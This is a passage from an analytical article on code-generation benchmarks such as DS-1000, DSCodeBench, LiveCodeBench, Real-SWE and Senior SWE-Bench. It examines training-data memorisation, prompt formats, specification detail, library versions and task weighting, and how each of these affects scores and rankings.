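OpenAI also searched for memorised material more directly. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out details. All three models reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the task description, for at least some tasks. GPT-5 had been given the correct fix and could have hinted at it, so another model checked the strongest cases for hints. The results show that the models had seen some of the tasks, but don't measure how much this raised their scores.

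Memorisation may have little effect on rankings if competing models have seen much the same material. In *What the Specification Did Not Say*, Ding (2026) studied 35 published runs on SWE-Milestone, another benchmark with tests from public projects. Some of those tests depend on names or file paths that a model could not infer from the description. Removing these tests shifted scores within individual projects, but the overall ranking remained stable.

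DSCodeBench would benefit from a semantic perturbation on a sample of its tasks. For example, the reference solution for `contrastive_loss` multiplies the result by 2T, where T is an input. The team could change the task to require 3T and count how often models still write 2T. That rate would be equivalent to the 36% in the numpy-100 experiment, and much better evidence of memorisation than a similarity score.

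### Tasks newer than the model: LiveCodeBench

A model can't have memorised answers to problems published after its training data was collected. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects 511 problems from programming contests held between May 2023 and May 2024 and records the date of each. It scores each model only on problems that appeared after the model's training cutoff, or after its release if the developer has not published a cutoff.

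DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model, from a family released in September 2023, solved about 60% of the May 2023 problems from the contest site LeetCode but almost none of the September ones. With only about 18 LeetCode problems per month, these figures are rough. But the September problems can't simply have been much harder, because GPT-4 Turbo and the Claude 3 models showed no comparable drop. On problems from AtCoder, another contest site, all the models' scores stayed fairly stable. DeepSeek had most likely trained the model on LeetCode solutions. These are easy to collect from GitHub, where Zhou and colleagues traced leaked APPS tasks to 36 repositories with "leetcode" in their names.

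This approach would be hard to combine with the popularity filter that Lai and colleagues used. The filter kept 225 pandas questions from 2021 but only 8 from 2022, even with its lower thresholds for recent years. A fresh version of DS-1000 would need another way to choose useful questions, such as asking working data scientists to rate them.

Jain and colleagues also found a correlation of only 0.72 between results on their easy contest problems and results on HumanEval+, though they don't say whether this is Spearman's ρ or another type. Base models and closed commercial models did about equally well on both benchmarks, but many open models with extra training on instructions did well only on HumanEval+. One of them, a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters, solved 59.8% of HumanEval+ but 26.3% of the easy contest problems. It beat Gemini Pro on HumanEval+ and did considerably worse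 than Gemini Pro on the contest problems.

Jain and colleagues suspect overfitting, meaning that training improved the models more on HumanEval-style tasks than on other programming. This can happen without any leaked tasks, for instance if developers train a model on thousands of similar exercises. Zhang and colleagues likewise found models that did well on HumanEval and poorly on real users' requests.

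LiveCodeBench's contest problems are still puzzles, so models' relative scores can shift a good deal without any realistic tasks. If two models swap places between HumanEval and DS-1000, the cause may be that one of them was trained on HumanEval problems or similar ones. Fresh puzzles would therefore be a better comparison for realistic benchmarks than old ones. But comparing LiveCodeBench with HumanEval does not isolate the effect of freshness, because their problems also differ in difficulty and format.

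### Private code: Real-SWE

Companies have large amounts of unpublished code. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark made from private code that the company licensed from other businesses. It tests agents, which are models that work in steps with tools such as a terminal. Lee's similarly named *RealSWE* (2026) uses public SWE-bench tasks, so it lacks the protection of private code.

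In one task, a billing service is sending invoices without tax. The agent has to apply each business's tax rules, leave exempt customers untaxed and report settled sales to a tax service, using test versions of the outside services. The instructions describe the result the company needs, and the agent has to work out from the code how to achieve it. Knowledge of public tools still helps, as it would in a real job, but the agent can't have memorised the company's code or solution unless they had leaked.

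Specific Labs tested eight model-harness combinations on the benchmark's ten tasks, running each combination eight times per task. Most combinations used the model developer's own harness. The numbers of passing runs below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Harness | Passing runs out of 80 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 31 | 38.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex CLI | 27 | 33.8% |
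| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini CLI | 25 | 31.2% |
| GLM 5.3 | Claude Code | 23 | 28.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | Grok Build | 19 | 23.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Muse Code | 19 | 23.8% |
| Kimi K3 | Kimi Code | 15 | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex CLI | 13 | 16.2% |

Fable's lead over GPT-6 Astra is four runs, equal to half the attempts at one task. If all 80 runs were independent, the 95% margin of error on Fable's score would be about 11 points either way. But eight attempts at one task give little information about performance on other tasks. In the extreme case, where a model either always or never solves each task, the 80 runs amount to only ten observations, and the margin grows to about 30 points. For private company code in general, the right margin is somewhere between 11 and 30 points.

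Ten tasks are enough to show that current agents often fail at this kind of work. The 18-run gap between first and last place is also unlikely to be due to chance, at least on these tasks. The order of the top four could easily change with another ten tasks. Because the harnesses differ, even a clear gap would not show whether the model or the software around it was responsible.

*SWE-Bench Pro* is much larger, with 1,865 tasks from 41 code repositories. Eighteen of the repositories are private and belong to startups, 12 are open-source projects whose tasks the designers keep secret, and the remaining 11 are fully public. Scale Labs chose open-source projects with strict copyleft licences, hoping these would discourage developers from training models on the code. Such licences require people who distribute modified versions to share them on the same terms. When OpenAI applied its questioning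 method to the benchmark, it found some memorised material, but less than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

When a benchmark's tasks are private, outsiders can't check whether an agent failed because of its own mistake or because of a bad test. Keeping the tasks private is also hard, because testing a commercial model usually means sending the code to the developer's servers. The tasks then stay out of the model's training data only if the developer does not train on them.

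*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) compromises by using public code but keeping most of the tasks private. Engineers wrote 100 new change requests for 87 open-source projects. Pigott released 24 with their tests and results, so that others can inspect a sample, and kept the other 76 private. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.7% and Fable 5.1 scored 46.5%, the reverse of their order on Real-SWE. This 17-point gap over 100 tasks is much firmer evidence than Real-SWE's gap of half a task out of ten. However, the reversal does not show that private code favours Fable, because *ExpertCrowd-SWE* also differs from Real-SWE in giving partial credit and running every model in the same harness.

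## What the model is told: problem context and specification

Lai and colleagues call DS-1000 realistic, and Ouyang and colleagues say the same of DSCodeBench, but they disagree about what a realistic problem description looks like. DS-1000 keeps much of what people post on Stack Overflow, including code that doesn't work, error messages and examples of the desired output, because Lai and colleagues want to test whether models can handle it. Ouyang and colleagues consider the informality of DS-1000's descriptions a defect. Every description in DSCodeBench follows the same template and ends with a worked example.

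### A forum post and a specification

*DS-Bench* (Ouyang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the DSCodeBench paper, prints a description from each benchmark side by side. In the DS-1000 task, someone classifying image pixels wants to compute a cross-entropy loss. The person pastes a long function of their own, mentions two errors, and asks for a fix or a simpler method. The description ends with an instruction to use the default arguments and a line of code reserved for the answer. The two-line reference solution calls PyTorch's built-in loss instead of using the pasted function.

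Ouyang and colleagues found `contrastive_loss` by using those two lines as a search term. Its description names the arguments `q`, `k` and `T`, gives the shape of each array, explains the calculation and notes that the final loss is multiplied by 2T, all without a background story. In the worked example, T is 0.5 and the result is 0.2475.

The example does not show that the function must multiply by 2T. T is 0.5, so 2T equals 1, and a function that leaves out the multiplication also returns 0.2475. A model can learn about the factor only from the sentence that mentions it.

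The DS-1000 post is long and conversational, as Ouyang and colleagues say. They also call it vague, but the result it asks for is fairly clear, because the default arguments leave only one correct number for any given images and labels. The hard part is recognising that the pasted function will not lead to a solution. People who help colleagues with their code often have to make this kind of judgement. The description of `contrastive_loss` contains nothing that a model would have to discard.

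Failed attempts can also contain useful information. In another DS-1000 task, a user has tried to combine a list of tensors (PyTorch's arrays) into one larger tensor with `torch.tensor`. The call fails with the error that only one-element tensors can be converted to Python numbers, which shows that an ordinary conversion won't work. The correct call is `torch.stack`.

In a NumPy task, a user wants to remove zeros and adjacent repeats, so that `[0,0,1,1,1,2,2,0,1,3,3,3]` becomes `[1,2,1,3]`. The user adds that the only function they know, `np.unique`, would delete too much. Codex-002 answered with `np.unique` anyway. A tidy specification would have left out the user's remark about `np.unique`, so it would not have exposed this mistake.

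DS-1000's questions are still tidier than those on Stack Overflow because its annotators favoured clear questions and edited them. The two benchmarks differ in the amount of cleanup.

### Completion and insertion prompts

The code models of 2022 mostly continued text instead of replying to requests, so Lai and colleagues had to decide how to present the gap in the code. One of their two official formats, the *insertion* prompt, marks where the missing code belongs and includes the lines before and after it. If the last line is `print(result)`, for example, it shows that the answer belongs in a variable named `result`.

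In a *completion* prompt, the model sees only what comes before the gap, so Lai and colleagues moved the information from the lines after the gap to before it. In the cross-entropy task, for example, the line `loss = ...` has a comment stating that the solution goes in this variable.

Codex-002 solved 39.2% of DS-1000 tasks with completion prompts and 43.3% with insertion prompts. The 155 Matplotlib tasks have only one prompt format, so the whole difference comes from the other 845 tasks, where it is almost 5 points. The largest gain was in TensorFlow, from 39.3% to 53.4%, but TensorFlow has only 45 tasks, so the gain is about six tasks.

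Lai and colleagues suspect that models trained to fill gaps make better use of the later lines. The score of their other insertion model, InCoder-6B, rose only from 7.4% to 7.5%, which gives little support to this idea, but it solved so few tasks that a real benefit could be hard to see. Codex-002's scores differed by four points between prompt formats, with the same tasks and nearly the same information, so a DS-1000 score should be reported with its prompt format.

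Models are still used for code completion, which remains difficult even for strong ones. On DevBench, GPT-5.5 scored highest of the models Kumarappan and colleagues tested, at 43.5%, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro at 43.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 40.5%. The scores are low partly because DevBench's tasks deliberately leave some requirements unstated.

### Answers that the harness could not use

Most people now use *instruct* models, which have had extra training in following requests, but DS-1000's prompts were not designed for them. An instruct model given the cross-entropy task may return a complete program that repeats the imports, defines a function and stores the answer under a new name. Even if the calculation is correct, a harness that looks for the answer in `loss` would not find it.

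Ouyang and colleagues tested seven open instruct models on DS-1000. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 0.5% of the tasks, while the 14B and 32B versions solved 32.3% and 41.9%. On DSCodeBench, where the reference solutions are about six times as long, the 7B model solved 11.6%. A model that can write those longer functions can surely solve more than 0.5% of DS-1000, so that score is not a sensible measure of its skill.

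Ouyang and colleagues attribute such results mainly to DS-1000's code context. Models often returned nothing, or code without the required structure, and some repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. This plausibly explains the 0.5%. Two of their other explanations are weaker. They believe that models imitate the short reference solutions, but the prompt doesn't include those solutions. They also blame the small number of tests, but fewer tests make it easier for wrong code to pass, so this can't explain a score near zero.

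DeepSeek's own results make the problem clearer. *DeepSeek-Coder* (2024) gives DS-1000 scores for the base models, which simply continue text, using completion prompts:

| Size of DeepSeek-Coder | Base model, DeepSeek's run | Instruct model, Ouyang and colleagues' run |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 16.2% | 12.2% |
| 6.7B | 30.5% | 17.2% |
| 33B | 40.2% | 13.6% |

The models and the harness both differ in this comparison, so the scores are not directly comparable. DeepSeek's paper has no DS-1000 results for the instruct models, and the overview in *Large Language Models for Code Summarization* (2024) leaves those entries blank. But the extra training did not make the 33B model worse at coding in general, since the instruct version scored 79.3% on HumanEval and the base version scored 56.1%.

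Ouyang and colleagues treat the 33B model's low score, which is below the 6.7B model's, as evidence that DS-1000 is unreliable. But in DeepSeek's run, scores on the same benchmark rise steadily with model size. The low score is therefore more likely to come from the combination of instruct models, completion-style prompts and a strict harness than from the tasks. That combination also makes any ranking from the runs that used it suspect.

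Benchmark papers could help readers spot this by reporting how many answers were empty, would not run, lacked the required variable, or ran but gave a wrong result. Only the last group is clear evidence about programming. If 900 of a model's answers were in the first three groups, readers would know to distrust the score.

### The same benchmark with longer descriptions

The two versions of DSCodeBench show how much a score can depend on the problem description. The preprint and the published paper have the same number of tasks for each library and the same average solution length, 22.5 lines. But the average description grew from 276 words in the preprint to 474 in the published paper, and all ten models scored higher.

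| Model | Preprint, pass@1 | Published paper, pass@1 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20.2% | 39.2% | +19.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.7% | 34.2% | +17.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 14.7% | 30.7% | +16.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 14.8% | 22.9% | +8.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 10.0% | 21.3% | +11.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 7.4% | 11.6% | +4.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 15.5% | 22.2% | +6.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 11.3% | 20.5% | +9.2 |
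| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 10.5% | 16.3% | +5.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 5.4% | 7.6% | +2.2 |

The main stated change to the descriptions is a required section on the logic of the code, which the published paper adds to the four parts listed in the preprint. This is a difference of degree, because the preprint's prompt for writing descriptions already requested a step-by-step explanation, and its description of `contrastive_loss` included the main steps and the factor 2T.

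GPT-4o's results fit the idea that the earlier descriptions left out essential details. A missing constant such as 2T makes almost every output wrong, whereas an overlooked special case usually causes a partial failure. GPT-4o's average number of fully correct answers rose by 190, while the number that failed every test fell by 200. The number that passed only some tests hardly changed, from 95 to 105.

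Descriptions for the plotting libraries already averaged about 452 words in the preprint, and no library averages more than 515 in the published version, so they grew by at most about 63 words on average. Descriptions for each of the other eight libraries grew by at least 170. GPT-4o gained about 10 points on the plotting tasks and 21 on the rest, which is consistent with longer descriptions helping. But the 10-point gain with little added text suggests that something else changed too.

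The SciPy results support the same conclusion. GPT-4o rose from 28.3% to 48.2% on these tasks, while DeepSeek-Coder-33B fell from 16.1% to 2.7%. The DeepSeek models with 6.7, 15.7 and 33 billion parameters all scored 2.7%, or three of 112 tasks. A clearer description should not lower a model's score, and three models of such different sizes are unlikely to match by chance. A technical fault that affected only the open models seems more likely than a loss of ability.

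The reference code may also have changed. Both versions describe rebuilding the GitHub code and removing its file operations, partly to prevent leaks, but only the published paper mentions changing parameter names, lines and control flow. The comparison therefore suggests that fuller descriptions raised the scores but can't show by how much. Ouyang and colleagues could test this by running the same models on the same code and tests, with and without the logic section.

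The revision of DSCodeBench weakens the claim that code from GitHub makes a much harder benchmark. GPT-4o scored 24.9 points lower on DSCodeBench than on DS-1000 in the preprint, but only 5.9 points lower in the published paper. About three quarters of the gap disappeared, although the source of the tasks and the length of the solutions stayed the same.

The order of the models changed less than their scores. The rank correlation between the two versions is 0.92, and GPT-3.5-turbo moved from fifth to third. But GPT-4o's lead over the best open model grew from 4.7 to 16.3 points, so someone deciding whether an open model was good enough could have reached a different conclusion from each version.

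### Changing only the prompt

Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, ran the kind of controlled comparison that the two versions of DSCodeBench can't provide, though on a different question. They kept the tasks and tests of HumanEval+ fixed and varied three parts of the prompt:

- The *output format* was free text, JSON (a format for structured data) or XML tags around the code.
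- The *persona* was absent, a generic developer, or a senior Python developer with 15 years of experience.
- The *urgency* was absent, a request for care, or a story about a system failure that put the user's job at risk.

This gives 27 combinations. Five OpenAI models each answered all 164 tasks once under every combination, for a total of 22,140 answers.

| Model | Plain prompt | Lowest score | Highest score |
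|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.8% | 70.1% | 84.8% |
| GPT-4o | 79.3% | 75.0% | 87.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 87.2% | 83.5% | 90.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.6% | 84.8% | 90.9% |
| o3-mini | 59.8% | 59.8% | 91.5% |

The persona barely changed the average scores of the four GPT models. The format mattered for the GPT-4o family. Averaged over the other settings, GPT-4o scored 81.0% with JSON and 86.0% with XML. For each of the two GPT-4.1 models, the scores with JSON and XML differed by less than a percentage point.

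Jadhav and colleagues emphasise that combined instructions do more harm than tests of each one alone would predict. For GPT-4o-mini, adding up the separate effects of JSON, the senior persona and moderate urgency (a request for care) predicts a score of 85.4%. The model scored 73.2%, only one task below the plain prompt's 73.8%. JSON and moderate urgency had each raised the score when used alone, and the senior persona had slightly lowered it, but the gains disappeared when the three were combined. For GPT-4o, none of the eight prompts with all three kinds of instruction scored below the plain one. The study gives good evidence that the effects of instructions don't add up, but much weaker evidence that combined instructions make a model worse than it would be without them.

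The o3-mini results seem to reflect another harness problem. The model scored 59.8% with the plain prompt but 88.6% when it had to put its code in JSON. Jadhav and colleagues suggest that a fixed format complements the model's hidden reasoning. But the model scored at least 77% with every prompt that included any of the added instructions, even those that added only a persona or a sense of urgency. A persona is unlikely to make a model that much better at programming, but it could change the form of the reply and make the code easier for the harness to find.

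Jadhav and colleagues had to solve one such problem. Models that put code inside JSON sometimes wrote line breaks that the harness misread, and pass rates were close to zero without a repair step. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's 0.5% on DS-1000 could have an equally mundane cause.

These experiments vary the required answer format and the framing of the request, but not how completely the description defines the task. They can still be compared with DSCodeBench because both studies tested GPT-4o. Its HumanEval+ scores varied by at most 12.8 points across all 27 prompts, while its score rose by 19 points between the two versions of DSCodeBench. The comparison is rough because HumanEval+ leaves less room for improvement, but it is weak evidence that the content of the descriptions mattered as well as their layout.

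### Short instructions and tests written afterwards

DSCodeBench's descriptions became longer, but Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, from June 2026, gives agents short instructions that read like messages between colleagues. It has 100 tasks from 12 open-source projects.

One message concerns a service that copies data from a database. The database must keep its log of changes until the service confirms it has processed them. The confirmations have stopped advancing, so the log grows for hours until someone restarts the service. The writer has noticed that the trouble starts after a certain kind of large transaction and wants the agent to find and fix the cause. The message is 549 characters long and doesn't mention any function or file.

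Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* contrasts this with an instruction from SWE-Bench Pro that is more than ten times as long. In that task, an import program stores the text "London ; New York ; Paris : Berlitz Publishing" as a publisher's name instead of separating the places from the publisher. The instruction includes steps to reproduce the fault, names the functions to create and their files, and specifies what one function must return for an empty input. The two instructions are for different tasks, so the comparison of their lengths is only illustrative.

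The instruction is long because it has to include details that the tests depend on. Such tasks are usually graded by running the tests that the project's developers wrote for their fix. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* list a well-specified issue description among the assumptions behind this method. If the tests call a function named `get_location_and_publisher`, a correct solution that uses another name will fail, so the instruction has to give the name.

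For bug reports, Snorkel AI mostly avoids the problem by testing how the running program behaves. A test can check whether the confirmations advance, regardless of which functions the agent changed. New features are harder to test this way, because two good solutions may use different commands or page layouts. For these tasks, an expert writes a recipe for what to check, and a *validation agent* based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 turns the recipe into tests that fit the submitted solution.

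To check the validation agent, Snorkel AI runs it three times on the reference solution and three times on the unchanged project. The team rejects the task unless the agent accepts the reference solution every time and never approves the unchanged code. This catches gross errors, but these two cases are the easiest to tell apart, so the check doesn't show how often the agent would accept a solution that is almost right or reject a good one that looks unlike the reference. In trials with Claude Opus 4.8, the extra step added a median of 11% to the running time, which is not a major obstacle.

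Claude Opus 5.5 passed the correctness checks in 61.8% of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 60.0%. When Snorkel AI also required solutions to meet quality standards, such as following the project's conventions and avoiding unnecessary code, the scores fell to 39.3% and 36.8%. The instructions omit many of these conventions because an experienced engineer would pick them up from the existing code. Two language models assign part of the quality score, so it is less reliable than the correctness score.

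The tasks differ from those in other benchmarks in more than instruction length, so these figures can't establish whether short instructions lower scores. Snorkel AI could test this directly, because each task also has a "guided" version that adds hints without prescribing the solution. Running the same agents on both versions would show how much the missing information matters, but the leaderboard doesn't include that comparison.

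Senior SWE-Bench also has two sets of published scores. On the stricter measure, its home page lists 16.0% for GPT-5.5 and 24.0% for Claude Opus 4.8, but the current leaderboard lists 29.5% and 30.5% for the same models with the same settings. Snorkel AI does not explain the change. As with DSCodeBench, a score means little unless the reader knows which version of the benchmark it came from.

### How much a description should settle

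Short descriptions are unfair when the tests accept only one of several reasonable answers. Suppose a description leaves m choices open, and a good programmer has a probability p of making each choice the way the tests require. If the choices are independent, then even a programmer who makes no mistakes passes with probability

pᵐ

If a specification leaves three choices open and a model has an 80% chance of guessing each one correctly, it has a 0.8³, or 51%, chance of guessing all three. Almost half of the attempts would fail for reasons unrelated to skill. Models that remembered the original code, as GPT-5.2 remembered Django's `edit_only`, would also have an advantage.

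A benchmark designer can state implementation choices in the problem description or write tests that accept any reasonable choice. DSCodeBench states them in the description, which takes little effort and makes grading simple. But its tests compare a function's output with that of one reference implementation, so the description has to specify nearly every decision in that code. For example, a model could not guess the factor 2T from the name `contrastive_loss`. A description with all these details also includes instructions for solving the problem.

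The cross-entropy question in DS-1000 needs far less explanation, even though its tests also compare numbers, because the user wants a standard quantity that PyTorch's default settings define. A task that starts from a need can often leave the method open if the need determines the result. Tasks built from existing code usually have to specify the method, unless the designer replaces the exact comparison with checks that the solution serves the code's purpose.

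The full descriptions in DSCodeBench also remove the work of finding out what someone wants. On the job, a programmer might look at the data, ask a question or piece together requirements from several colleagues. The benchmark's scores are therefore most relevant to people who already write detailed specifications. Someone who plans to give an agent a two-sentence bug report will learn more from Senior SWE-Bench, provided its validation agent grades fairly.

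The two demands conflict less if designers separate arbitrary details from the method. For `contrastive_loss`, they could keep the argument names, array shapes and loss formula but drop the list of programming steps. The tests would remain fair, and the model would have to work out the array operations itself. Designers could then compare scores with and without the steps to see how much the steps help the model.

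## Which libraries appear, and how the mix sets the score

Even a complete problem description does not explain how NumPy or pandas works. The model must have learned that in training, or look it up if the harness allows it. Models perform much better with some libraries than with others, so a benchmark's overall score depends partly on which libraries its designers chose and how many tasks use each one.

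### What library tasks demand

The puzzle `incr_list` requires only a loop and an addition, but a library task also requires knowledge of code that someone else wrote. In one DS-1000 task, a user wants to delete the diagonal of a sparse matrix, a SciPy data type that saves memory by normally storing only the nonzero entries. The obvious call, `setdiag(0)`, sets the diagonal to zero but keeps the zeros in storage, so the reference solution also calls `eliminate_zeros()` to remove them. A good programmer who had never used SciPy could not deduce that function's name.

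Array shapes cause another kind of difficulty. One TensorFlow task gives the lengths 4, 3, 5 and 2 and asks for a grid of four rows and eight columns. Each row must start with as many 1s as its length and end with 0s, so the first row is four 1s followed by four 0s. The reference solution compares the lengths with the numbers 0 to 7. TensorFlow can't directly compare four numbers with eight, so the solution turns the lengths into a 4 × 1 column and the other numbers into a 1 × 8 row. TensorFlow then stretches both to 4 × 8 and compares them cell by cell.

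Data types matter most when a task uses two libraries together. In one DS-1000 task, a user passes a pandas table to `preprocessing.scale` and gets back a NumPy array without the row and column names, which the solution has to restore. DS-1000 counts this as a scikit-learn task, although half the work is in pandas.

In DSCodeBench, Ouyang and colleagues found that mismatched shapes and types were common errors, particularly with NumPy, TensorFlow and PyTorch.

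### The same code under another version

Code that works in one release of a library can fail in another. For example, Lai and colleagues note that only newer releases of TensorFlow accept `tf.math.reciprocal(A)`. They therefore run every DS-1000 answer with fixed library versions, the latest that work with Python 3.7.10. These include pandas 1.3.5, NumPy 1.21.6 and TensorFlow 2.10.0.

Fixed library versions keep results from different years comparable, but the benchmark becomes outdated as the libraries change. For example, pandas added `DataFrame.map` in version 2.1, so an answer that uses it works in current pandas but fails in DS-1000.

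*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can write code for a specific library version. Its 328 tasks cover documented changes in 26 libraries. Each prompt names the required version, and the benchmark runs the answer with that version. One task asks for a violin plot, a chart of a distribution's shape, in Seaborn 0.13.0. GPT-4o-mini set the smoothing with the argument `bw`, which that release deprecates in favour of `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`. The test rejected the answer for using `bw`, so in this case it checked for up-to-date usage rather than a correct chart.

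The best model in that study, OpenAI's o1, solved 51.2% of the tasks in one attempt. Models did much better when they could see the error from a failed sample test and try again. GPT-4.1-mini, for instance, rose from 44.2% to 68.0%. An agent that runs its own code would probably catch many of these mistakes too.

Newer models still do worse on the parts of a library that have changed. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) covers 29 versions of NumPy, SciPy and PyTorch. It compares functions that stayed the same in every version with functions that developers added, removed or altered. Models have to fill in missing calls in real code, name a function from its description, and recall its arguments.

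GPT-5.5 averaged 92.3% on the stable functions and 86.1% on the changed ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 89.3% and 82.4%. Adding a description of the missing function raised scores on the call-completion task by 10 to 20 points, but adding the library's version number made almost no difference. In a further test, Sonnet 4.6 could search the web on 16,444 PyTorch tasks that stated the version, but it never did so.

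Cipollone and colleagues call the models "version-oblivious" and blame confusion between versions, but their error counts only partly support this. When GPT-5.5 chose a wrong function, it rarely picked one from another version. Functions from other versions made up at most 1.1% of all its answers in any library. Confusion was more common when models had to list a function's arguments. Models may simply be less familiar with changed functions, because less code using the latest form existed at training time. The scoring also requires the exact function name and doesn't run the code, so an equally good alternative counts as wrong.

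The rankings barely changed. All 13 models scored lower on changed functions than on stable ones, but their order was the same, except that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 swapped places at the top. Those two were within 0.3 points of each other on both sets of functions. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) found a similar pattern. When models chose library versions themselves, they tended to pick releases from before 2022, many of which rely on a component that Python 3.12 no longer includes. Compatibility therefore varied with the Python version, but with one of the two prompt styles tested, the models ranked in the same order on all four Python versions.

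A design from *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) could measure DS-1000's version problem. The paper's VersionExec benchmark runs tasks with two sets of libraries, an older one that includes pandas 1.3.5 and a newer one that includes pandas 2.0.3. If a model's code fails only with the older set, the model can do the task but has used a newer interface.

### Library lists and weights

DS-1000 covers seven libraries. DSCodeBench covers the same seven and adds Seaborn for statistical charts, Keras for neural networks and LightGBM for prediction with decision trees. The table shows the number of tasks for each library, with the scores of the best model in each study.

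| Library | DS-1000 tasks | Codex-002 on DS-1000 | DSCodeBench tasks | GPT-4o on DSCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pandas | 291 | 30.1% | 92 | 36.6% |
| NumPy | 220 | 46.5% | 131 | 40.5% |
| Matplotlib | 155 | 57.0% | 105 | 21.0% |
| scikit-learn | 115 | 53.7% | 108 | 48.5% |
| SciPy | 106 | 34.8% | 112 | 48.2% |
| PyTorch | 68 | 47.7% | 101 | 59.1% |
| TensorFlow | 45 | 53.4% | 110 | 45.2% |
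| Keras | – | – | 104 | 38.5% |
| Seaborn | – | – | 83 | 14.1% |
| LightGBM | – | – | 54 | 29.0% |
| **All** | **1,000** | **43.3%** | **1,000** | **39.2%** |

The overall score is a weighted mean of the library scores:

overall score = Σ (nₗ / N) × sₗ

Here nₗ is the number of tasks for library l, N is the total number of tasks and sₗ is the model's score on that library. GPT-4o's library scores run from 14.1% to 59.1%, so its overall score could fall anywhere in that range, depending on each library's share of the tasks.

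DS-1000 and DSCodeBench weight libraries very differently. Pandas accounts for 29% of DS-1000 but 9% of DSCodeBench. The deep-learning libraries PyTorch, TensorFlow and Keras together account for 32% of DSCodeBench, while PyTorch and TensorFlow account for 11% of DS-1000. For someone who mostly cleans tables, the pandas row of DSCodeBench is therefore a much better guide than the overall score.

Neither set of weights follows a measure of what people need. Lai and colleagues found 8,258 sufficiently popular Stack Overflow questions about TensorFlow and 1,965 about PyTorch, but DS-1000 has more PyTorch tasks than TensorFlow tasks. Question counts are also an imperfect guide to need, because they favour older and more confusing libraries.

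GPT-4o scored 39.2% on DSCodeBench, 5.9 points lower than on DS-1000. The libraries DSCodeBench added lowered its score, which would have been 42.8% on the original seven alone. But the overall difference in library mix accounts for almost none of the gap between the benchmarks, because weighting GPT-4o's DSCodeBench score for each library by that library's share of DS-1000 gives 39.6%.

### When the mix decides which model wins

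DeepSeek-Coder-33B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had nearly equal scores on DSCodeBench, and the choice of libraries decides which of them comes out ahead. Multiplying each library score by the number of tasks gives the average number each model solved:

| Library | Tasks | DeepSeek-Coder-33B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| NumPy | 131 | 36.9 | 44.0 |
| pandas | 92 | 13.7 | 16.0 |
| SciPy | 112 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
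| scikit-learn | 108 | 46.7 | 32.3 |
| Matplotlib | 105 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| TensorFlow | 110 | 41.0 | 47.3 |
| PyTorch | 101 | 48.4 | 45.3 |
| **Seven shared libraries** | **759** | **192.8** | **191.3** |
| Seaborn | 83 | 8.0 | 12.4 |
| Keras | 104 | 14.7 | 18.0 |
| LightGBM | 54 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| **All ten libraries** | **1,000** | **222.4** | **228.7** |

DeepSeek leads by 1.5 tasks on the seven shared libraries, but Qwen leads by 6.3 tasks on all ten. Qwen would also lead on the seven shared libraries alone if they appeared in DS-1000's proportions, by 216.0 to 211.8 per thousand tasks, mainly because pandas and NumPy would count for more.

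Neither lead is good evidence that one model is better. Ouyang and colleagues ran each model three times, and the number of tasks solved on the full benchmark had a standard deviation of 2.6 for both. DeepSeek's lead of 1.5 tasks is smaller than that, while Qwen's lead of 6.3 is large enough that Qwen would probably lead again if both models were rerun on the same tasks.

Qwen's lead might not hold on a new set of tasks. With 1,000 tasks and a score near 22%, chance in which tasks were included gives each model's total a standard error of about 13 tasks. Some of this error cancels out in the comparison because both models attempted the same tasks. But the absolute differences between the models in the ten library rows add up to about 42 tasks. If the models disagreed on just those 42, the standard error of the gap would be √42, or 6.5 tasks, which is as large as Qwen's lead.

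The scikit-learn row is more informative because DeepSeek solved 43.2% of those tasks and Qwen 29.9%. This is the largest of ten gaps, and picking out the largest tends to overstate the true difference. Still, someone who mainly uses scikit-learn had more reason to try DeepSeek than the overall scores suggest.

Library weights matter much less when one model leads on almost every library. GPT-4o beat Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on all of them except Seaborn, where Qwen led by 0.8 points. If the other nine libraries kept their relative shares, Seaborn would have to make up about 96% of the tasks before Qwen came out ahead overall.

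### Low scores on charts

Ouyang and colleagues conclude from the Matplotlib and Seaborn scores that data visualization remains difficult for language models. The grading may partly explain these scores. For these two libraries, they compare an image of the model's chart with an image of the reference chart using structural similarity, which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches. They average the result over the red, green and blue channels, and a chart passes if the average is above 0.5.

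This threshold can let wrong charts through, because most charts contain a lot of white space. Suppose 60% of the area is blank in both images. Those patches match perfectly, so the average is 0.6 even if the rest has nothing in common. A chart with the right data and labels can also fail, because a different figure size or legend position can shift everything in the image.

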